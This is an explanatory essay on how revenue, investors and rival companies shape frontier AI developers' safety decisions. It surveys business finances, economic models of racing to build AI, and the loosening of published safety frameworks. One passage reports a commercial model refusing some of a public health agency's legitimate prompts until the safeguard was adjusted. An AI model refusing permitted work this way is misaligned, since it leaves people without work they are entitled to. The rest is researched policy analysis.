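# Commercial Pressure on AI Companies' Safety Decisions and How to Govern It

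## How AI companies earn money and make safety decisions

Commercial pressure is the effect that gaining or losing money, or the prospect of it, has on a company's decisions. In artificial intelligence, it matters most at the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Each decides how long to test a new model, when to release it, which safeguards to keep, which uses to forbid and when to withdraw it. Each also needs money from customers, advertisers, governments or investors, and any of these groups can make a cautious or a careless decision expensive.

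### Safety decisions from training to retirement

AI companies make five kinds of safety decisions between the end of a model's training and its retirement. The division of labor below is typical, but it varies between companies, and most disclose little about it.

| Decision | What the company chooses | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | How long to test, for which dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders take part | Safety researchers design and run the tests; the executives who set the launch date determine how much time they have |
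| Release | Whether to release the model, when, and to whom | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal safety group |
| Safeguards | Which requests the model refuses and what monitoring runs alongside it | Safety and product teams, with executives settling disagreements |
| Permitted uses | What customers may not do with the model | Policy and legal staff; the chief executive for the most contested contracts |
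| Withdrawal | When to pull a faulty model or retire an old one | Executives, except where the model runs on a customer's own systems |

AI companies' most formal rules on testing and release are in their safety frameworks, published documents that set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for (such as help with building biological weapons) and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 versions, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate made the final decision on release after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's chief executive shared the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer. At both companies, the person who answers to investors for revenue also helped decide whether a model was safe enough to sell. Each company also writes its own framework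 and can change it.

AI companies use contract terms, called a usage policy, to forbid customers certain uses of a model. In Anthropic's data agreement for schools, for example, the school agrees that it and its users may use the service only in compliance with the policy.

The terms can differ between customers. The best-documented case is Anthropic's work for the US Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War), because a lawsuit made the details public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and binds users to its usage policy.

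Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has fewer safeguards. Its monitoring system records risk scores but cannot interrupt the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. As of January 2026, its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic and the Pentagon later disputed these two limits, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so in practice the Pentagon decides whether to withdraw it.

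Customers also shape safeguards in less dramatic ways. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. At the agency's request, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to change the safeguard so that the model was usable for the agency's work. The change may well have been right, since a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases.

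### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four lines of business: consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings, usage-based APIs and advertising. An API, or application programming interface, lets another company's software send requests to a model, and the customer usually pays according to usage. AI companies also get money from government contracts and outside investors.

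**Subscriptions and business sales.** Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee until they cancel. Business customers each pay much more. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, reports that about 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026 and supplied 74% of its revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10%.

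Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). All three also compete with Anthropic for users. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, much of it easy to lose because customers had made no long-term commitment. Anthropic's contracts for computing equipment, by contrast, run for years (Franzen, 2026).

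**Advertising.** OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company reports its ad revenue as an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For example, revenue of $250 million in three months is a run rate of $1 billion.

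A run rate projects annual revenue from a short recent period, so one good month can inflate it. OpenAI's advertising run rate reached $1 billion in August 2026. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives later figures from OpenAI's finance chief of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. The rate may fall again by the end of January. A run rate can also be far higher than the revenue a company has already earned. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), but its actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

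**Government contracts.** In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also does government business indirectly. Agencies use Claude through partner platforms, and defense contractors build it into products they sell to the government.

**Outside investment.** Investors have provided more money than customers have. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus. In November, the company's initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That was more than twice its revenue for the preceding year.

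Buyers of those shares own part of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect most of the board. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, but it does not have such a trust. This legal structure requires directors to balance these interests but does not specify how much revenue they should give up for a month of extra testing.

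### Revenue and losses

Zitron (2026) made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified the documents. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) collected press reports of what OpenAI told its investors about the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's 2025 results come from its prospectus, as reported by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'* and Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

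| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07bn | about $21bn | about $38.5bn | TechSpot; Zitron |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10bn | $10.9bn (adjusted) | no figure | Dina |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 12 times that of 2024 | over $8bn | $42bn | Dina; Almazora |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.3bn | $1.26bn | $104bn | Nolan; Dina; Sacra |

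The operating loss, which is the gap between revenue and the cost of running the business, is a better guide than the net loss to how much outside money a company needs. The net loss also includes items such as changes in the value of financial contracts. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Notes and similar instruments account for $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss.

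OpenAI's operating costs are much higher relative to its revenue than Anthropic's. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, on an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs. Its revenue had grown by almost half in three months, but its loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Anthropic spent about $1.04 per dollar of revenue over the first nine months of the year, with all costs included. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. That is a little generous, since Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of payments, but it is fair to say the company is close to breaking even. The two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner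 sales.

Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their existing businesses, while OpenAI, on its current figures, has to keep raising money from investors. According to their 2024 annual reports, Google's parent Alphabet made a profit of $100 billion on revenue of $350 billion, about three quarters of it from advertising. Meta made a profit of $62 billion on revenue of $165 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. Neither company's published accounts give a separate profit or loss for AI models.

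### What a share of revenue leaves out

A customer's share of revenue may be a poor measure of its influence. The Pentagon's payments to Anthropic and advertisers' payments to OpenAI come up repeatedly in arguments about commercial pressure, though each seems to be a small share of the company's revenue.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025, just before the award, was $1.16 billion, or about $2.3 billion annualized. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. OpenAI's advertising run rate was $1 billion in August, and the closest available comparison is the overall run rate of roughly $50 billion that the company gave investors for the end of September.

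| Payment | Yearly amount | Company total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, at signing | up to $100m | about $2.3bn | about 4% |
| Pentagon agreement, a year later | up to $100m | about $35bn | about 0.3% |
| ChatGPT advertising, August 2026 | $1bn | about $50bn | about 2% |

Yet Anthropic told the court that it feared its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if the government's full set of restrictions on the company remained in force. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's yearly ceiling of $100 million. The additional losses would come from other customers. The restrictions barred defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to the company with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration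 to a competing model.

The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a company asking a court for relief has an incentive to estimate its losses high. The judge also suspended the restrictions within a month, so their full effect is unknown. Whatever the exact sum, a government can affect what other customers buy in a way that a private customer of the same size generally cannot. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue.

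None of OpenAI's 100,000 advertisers can dictate terms to it alone, but together they help pay for the free version of ChatGPT. The service has more than a billion weekly users, and advertisers' spending on it went from nothing to a $1 billion run rate in under 200 days. Given OpenAI's losses, the advertising income it expects in three years may influence a product decision more than the 2% it receives now. This is an inference from the accounts, and confirming it would require evidence from actual decisions.

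Money can also influence a safety decision when no customer has asked for anything. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policy. That is roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion for the first half of the year alone, or at least eight times the Pentagon agreement's yearly ceiling. Stricter enforcement would have cost Anthropic some of that income.

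A customer's influence depends on its share of revenue, but also on how easily it can leave, whether other customers will follow, how fast its spending is growing and what else it controls.

Customers sometimes push AI companies toward more safety. Advertisers dislike seeing their names beside disturbing material, and OpenAI said in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that it was developing new ways to understand "brand suitability", meaning whether a conversation is a suitable place for a brand to appear. OpenAI also screens conversations to keep advertisements away from emotionally vulnerable people, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the same announcement. These measures govern where advertisements appear and do little to affect how long OpenAI tests a model for dangerous abilities.

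The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop limits on the use of its models, but it also required every new Claude model to pass security tests and independent evaluations before anyone could use it in operations. The Pentagon and the cloud providers ran these tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision.

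## How revenue and competition change the choice between speed and safety

Suppose a company has a model ready for release, and another month of testing would cost it $500 million in profit but cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost society $100 billion, of which the company would bear $20 billion. The month of testing is worth $1 billion to society (one percent of $100 billion) but only $200 million to the company, so the company releases the model, even if nobody there is reckless. It would wait only if it bore more than $50 billion of the loss, because one percent of that is the $500 million that waiting costs.

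In general, a company that cares only about its expected profit waits when

Δp × L > c

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident, L is the loss the company would bear, and c is the profit it gives up by waiting. Society's version has the whole loss, D, in place of L, and it adds u, the value that users lose while they wait:

Δp × D > c + u

The right choice also depends on how much users lose from a delay. If users of the model in the example lose $500 million, the delay's costs and benefits to society are equal at $1 billion. If they lose $1.5 billion, release is the right choice, and a company that had to pay the full $100 billion would wait when it should not. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, derive the level of liability that would lead a company without rivals to release at the best time for society. The formula is L = D/(1 + C), where D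 is the full harm and C is the users' benefit for each dollar of the company's profit. In the example, L is $50 billion if users gain as much as the company does, and $25 billion if they gain three times as much.

The inequality also assumes that waiting makes the model safer, which depends on how good the tests are. Choi and colleagues model a company that can either release now and learn from use whether its product is dangerous, or test for one period and release later. If the later period matters as much to the company as the first, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe products never changes the decision, and the company either releases at once or never releases. This result assumes the company can withdraw a bad product before it does more harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for a model that has helped someone build a weapon.

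Finally, Δp is a guess, because nobody can measure a one-point change in the chance of an event that has never happened. Staff who want to launch have a reason to guess low.

### A rival that will not wait

A competitor changes both sides of the inequality. Suppose a rival will release a similar model this month whatever the company does. Waiting would then cost the company $800 million, because some customers would leave for the rival, and would cut the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, because the rival's model could cause the same accident. The break-even loss rises from $50 billion to $160 billion, which is more than the accident would cost everyone combined, so even a company that had to pay for all the damage would release its model. Part of the $800 million is not a loss to society, since the customers who left would still be getting a service.

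Economists and philosophers have modeled this pressure for about a decade. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, each developer has some level of capability and trades some speed for safety. The fastest developer wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Each developer can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety a little, which encourages the others to do the same.

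*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

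In the model, each company also expects to gain from AGI until the number of companies passes a critical level, after which each expects to lose but races anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. In it, AGI is worth $100 billion to whichever company builds it first, all the companies have an equal chance, and there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would cost every company $300 billion, whether or not it raced.

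| Companies in the race | Expected result for each | Expected result for one that drops out while the rest race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$15bn | −$30bn |
| 3 | $0 | −$30bn |
| 4 | −$7.5bn | −$30bn |
| 6 | −$15bn | −$30bn |

With four companies, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out alone still faces the danger and gives up its chance at the prize. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, "they may as well participate". The result is somewhat worse in the actual model than in the table, because the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of companies.

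The critical number also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, they can improve safety when there are few companies, and the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. The following sketch is not the economists' own formula, but it behaves in the same way. Let n companies each have resources R and spend a share s of them on speed. Each company's expected payoff is

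U = R × s × [(1 − p)W − n × p × D] / (r + n × s × R)

where W is the prize, D is each company's loss in a catastrophe, p is the chance of catastrophe (which rises with s), and r is the rate at which companies discount the future. The payoff is zero when n = (1 − p)W/(pD), which is three companies with the numbers in the table.

When R is large, AGI arrives soon whatever any one company does, so a company gains or loses less time by changing its speed. Below the critical number, companies expect to gain from AGI and hurry to reach it. Extra resources make hurrying less important, so companies can spend a larger share on safety. Above the critical number, companies expect a loss and hold back mainly to postpone it. Extra resources shorten that postponement, so they spend a larger share on speed.

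A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry of two companies but help in an industry of six. This makes policy difficult because nobody knows how many companies the real industry would need for a limit to help. That number depends on the chance of catastrophe, about which experts disagree widely.

Competition can also make companies too slow to release. In Choi and colleagues' model, the first of two companies to release gains an advantage in market share, and the dangers of their products can be correlated, since most AI models are built in similar ways. A strong first-mover advantage and a high correlation both make premature release more likely. But if companies learn little from tests and could learn a great deal from each other's releases, each may prefer to let its rival go first. In this model, they then release early less often than would be best for them jointly.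 It is hard to think of a recent frontier model that a company held back for this reason, so premature release seems the more relevant case for now.

### Whether companies can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines what makes such an agreement difficult.

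In one model, each of two companies can permanently stop developing, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each also has some doubt about whether its rival is the kind of company that would ever stop. If trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, either an immediate stop or a race to disaster can be stable. Better monitoring does not always help. If a company can see sooner that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to go first. At moderate trust, this can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have held, and the early stop returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

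The two economists' later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is more hopeful. It assumes that companies can choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full race) and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading company is level with or behind safety knowledge. Once the leader moves ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own model improves and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's model improves.

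The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two thresholds:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.** This threshold is the extra growth in profit that both get when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the danger is smaller than that, racing pays better even after allowing for disaster.
- **Above (1 − g)α, an unconditional race cannot last.** This threshold is the extra growth one company gets from racing against a rival that races regardless. If the danger is greater, a company gains by slowing for a while even when its rival does not, and keeping pace with safety is stable.
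- **Between the two, either outcome can last.** Both companies would earn more by keeping pace with safety, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

In one numerical example in the paper, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss from misplaced trust is small, but it is enough to keep the race going.

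Restraint is harder to maintain when companies can keep a new model internal before releasing it, because a company that breaks the understanding to hold back can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay before release is short.

In this model, more danger produces more restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money, and even the prospect of extinction does not slow them. The two models seem to disagree because they make different assumptions about what a company gains by being first and what its restraint achieves. A larger catastrophe gives a company a reason to stop if both companies keep earning profits and each can see and respond to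 what the other does, but not if the winner gains lasting control over everyone else and rivals will press on regardless. Real AI companies are somewhere in between. They watch one another's releases closely but cannot see much of their rivals' unreleased work.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how much competition speeds up AI development. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

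Gan's central quantity is the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total danger. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would keep adding months as long as

V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate. A racing company accepts another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, κ is how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The last term is what a company can gain at its rivals' expense.

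With three companies, the hurdle is 0.25% a month under the common rule and 8.3% a month in the race. In the example at the start of this section, a month of delay cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. That is above the first hurdle but below the second, so companies would delay under the common rule but not in the race.

| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
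|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model also omits what customers gain from better AI, so the common rule is best for the companies but not necessarily for society.

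The exercise does show that discounting and shared danger cannot explain such a fast race on their own, since together they account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle. The contest's share of the danger is less clear. Removing only the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, the contest explains only 39% of the gap.

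Gan's model also suggests that if companies must do more safety work but face no limit on speed, they will race faster, which cancels some of the benefit. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, research would rise from 50% to 75% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%.

The models differ on whether one company can slow its rivals by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can help, and according to UChicago Harris, competitors respond to a convincing promise to slow down by doing the same. In Gan's main case, a small cut in one company's speed leaves its rivals' speed unchanged, and a large cut slows them only part of the way. All of these economists would expect a rule that binds every company to do more. This may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending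 heavily to stay ahead.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 online participants, who played companies developing a technology. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

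Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. For a participant who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

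The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Participants made more unsafe choices when they were behind, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. It gives limited support to the idea that people match a rival's risks.

### Safety that customers pay for

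In all the racing models, safety slows a company down and earns it nothing from customers. Yet a business that uses an AI model to serve its customers has good reason to want a safe one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore invest in more safety training, either by doing it with its own data or by paying the AI company more for a better model.

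In Tsoy's model, one AI company (the provider) sells access to several competing businesses. Their profits are, in simplified form:

Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's spending on safety

Business's profit = sales − production costs − cost of accidents − access fee − its own spending on safety

More safety training lowers the cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns. The provider does not pay for accidents, so it invests in safety only because a safer model is worth more to its customers, which lets it negotiate a higher fee.

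Competition among the business customers pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The same motive speeds up the races described above, but here it encourages safety.

More competitors do not always mean more safety, because each business then sells less and has less to gain from a safer model. Tsoy's formulas imply that going from two businesses to five cuts the benefit each gets from safer AI by about a third if their products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on his scale from zero to one).

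The provider, meanwhile, may invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every customer but bargaining gives the provider only part of its value. Customers would pay for more if they could act together, but they negotiate separately. The provider invests more when customers pay a fixed fee plus running costs than when the whole fee depends on use, because usage fees discourage customers from using the model. If that holds in practice, it is a small point against the usage-based sales that bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

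Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers frequent, fairly small accidents, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, which more training data steadily reduces. His results therefore do not contradict the racing models, which are about disasters that could end the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI companies in general. It predicts that fierce competition will lead them to spend considerably on safety for many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect research on rare catastrophes.

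Customers can notice when a chatbot insults people and switch to another, but they cannot easily tell which of two models is less likely to help someone make a biological weapon. The victims of such a weapon would also mostly be people who never bought either model. A company could therefore be right that its customers demand safety and still be underprepared for the worst disasters.

### Work that nobody measures

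The same problem exists inside companies. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed it in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper about how to pay employees who have several tasks. If an employer pays a bonus for the results that are easy to measure, employees do more of that work, partly by doing less of everything else. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on skills that the tests do not cover.

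In the simplest case an employee has one task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. The best bonus for the measured task then depends on

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and k is how much of the unmeasured work an employee drops for each extra hour of measured work. Suppose an hour of launch work is worth $100 and an hour spent looking for dangerous abilities is worth $300. If each extra hour on the launch takes half an hour from the search, the result is $100 − $150 = −$50. The company would do better to pay no launch bonus at all. The argument assumes that people will do some of the unmeasured work without being paid extra for it, which is probably true of many safety researchers.

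AI companies can track revenue, users and launch dates every week, but they cannot count catastrophes that did not happen. A safety bonus may not solve this, because the company would have to tie it to something measurable, such as the number of tests a model passes. Employees would then have a reason to work on passing those tests and neglect dangers the tests miss.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports two other approaches. Companies can keep bonuses weak where important work is hard to measure, or they can put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs so that a strong reward for one does not draw effort from the other. AI companies already separate some of these tasks by leaving the tests to safety researchers, but the chief executive still has to weigh revenue and safety together.

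## How rivals and investors affect testing and safety commitments

In models of AI companies racing each other, a developer relaxes its safeguards if rivals press ahead without them. Since 2025 several AI companies have weakened their safety commitments, and some have named competition as a reason. It is harder to tell how much financial motives affected any one decision, because few internal records are public and a company that wants to protect its revenue can give the same explanation as one that has come to think a rule is useless. The best evidence is usually the wording of the policies and the accounts of people who worked on them.

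### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

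In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed that standard. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

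Anthropic ended the unilateral promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept some promises to delay, but they apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and they depend on its rivals.

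| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
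| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No promise to delay |

The real industry probably looks most like the case of a close rival with weak safeguards, and there Anthropic no longer promises to wait.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might find the higher safety levels impossible to reach alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if one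 developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Revenue is not among these reasons, but people at Anthropic also spoke more bluntly about competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by the news site Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

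Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the fullest account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He explained that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The company would then have had to protect its models against government-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models tightly enough to have a similar effect.

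The old policy also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, his account is unusually direct evidence because it is a participant's description of pressure on the risk assessments themselves.

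Karnofsky argued that one company pausing alone would do little for safety and might look like crying wolf. He did not call the pressure commercial. The claim that a slowdown would have been "commercially devastating" is Gallagher's own interpretation, though a plausible one. Karnofsky does count business costs, since he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", but he says this is because costly rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety work.

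The timing fits a commercial explanation. Anthropic kept its promise when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, but dropped it before the more expensive levels arrived. That same month, it also made ASL-3 easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. Its stated reasons were that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of people. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". That time depended largely on how fast Anthropic chose to build and release its models.

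Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had presented the old policy as binding. One wrote that employees had said so more than a dozen times. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major revisions, though he had accepted in the post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky, through his wife, and Dario Amodei stood to gain enormously from a share listing. Their explanations could still be true, but this financial interest is a reason to read them carefully.

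Competition was clearly part of the cause, since Anthropic said so. It is much less clear whether its leaders worried more about losing revenue or about making a sacrifice that achieved nothing.

### Exceptions for rivals' releases

Other companies have made similar exceptions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

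Each company's exception makes sense on its own, but the combined effect may be harmful. Suppose company A releases a model with weak safeguards. Company B uses its exception to relax its safeguards a little, and company C can then cite both A and B to justify doing the same. Each step adds little risk compared with the models already available, but the total can be large. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how much it can relax its safeguards in one step, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept that promise.

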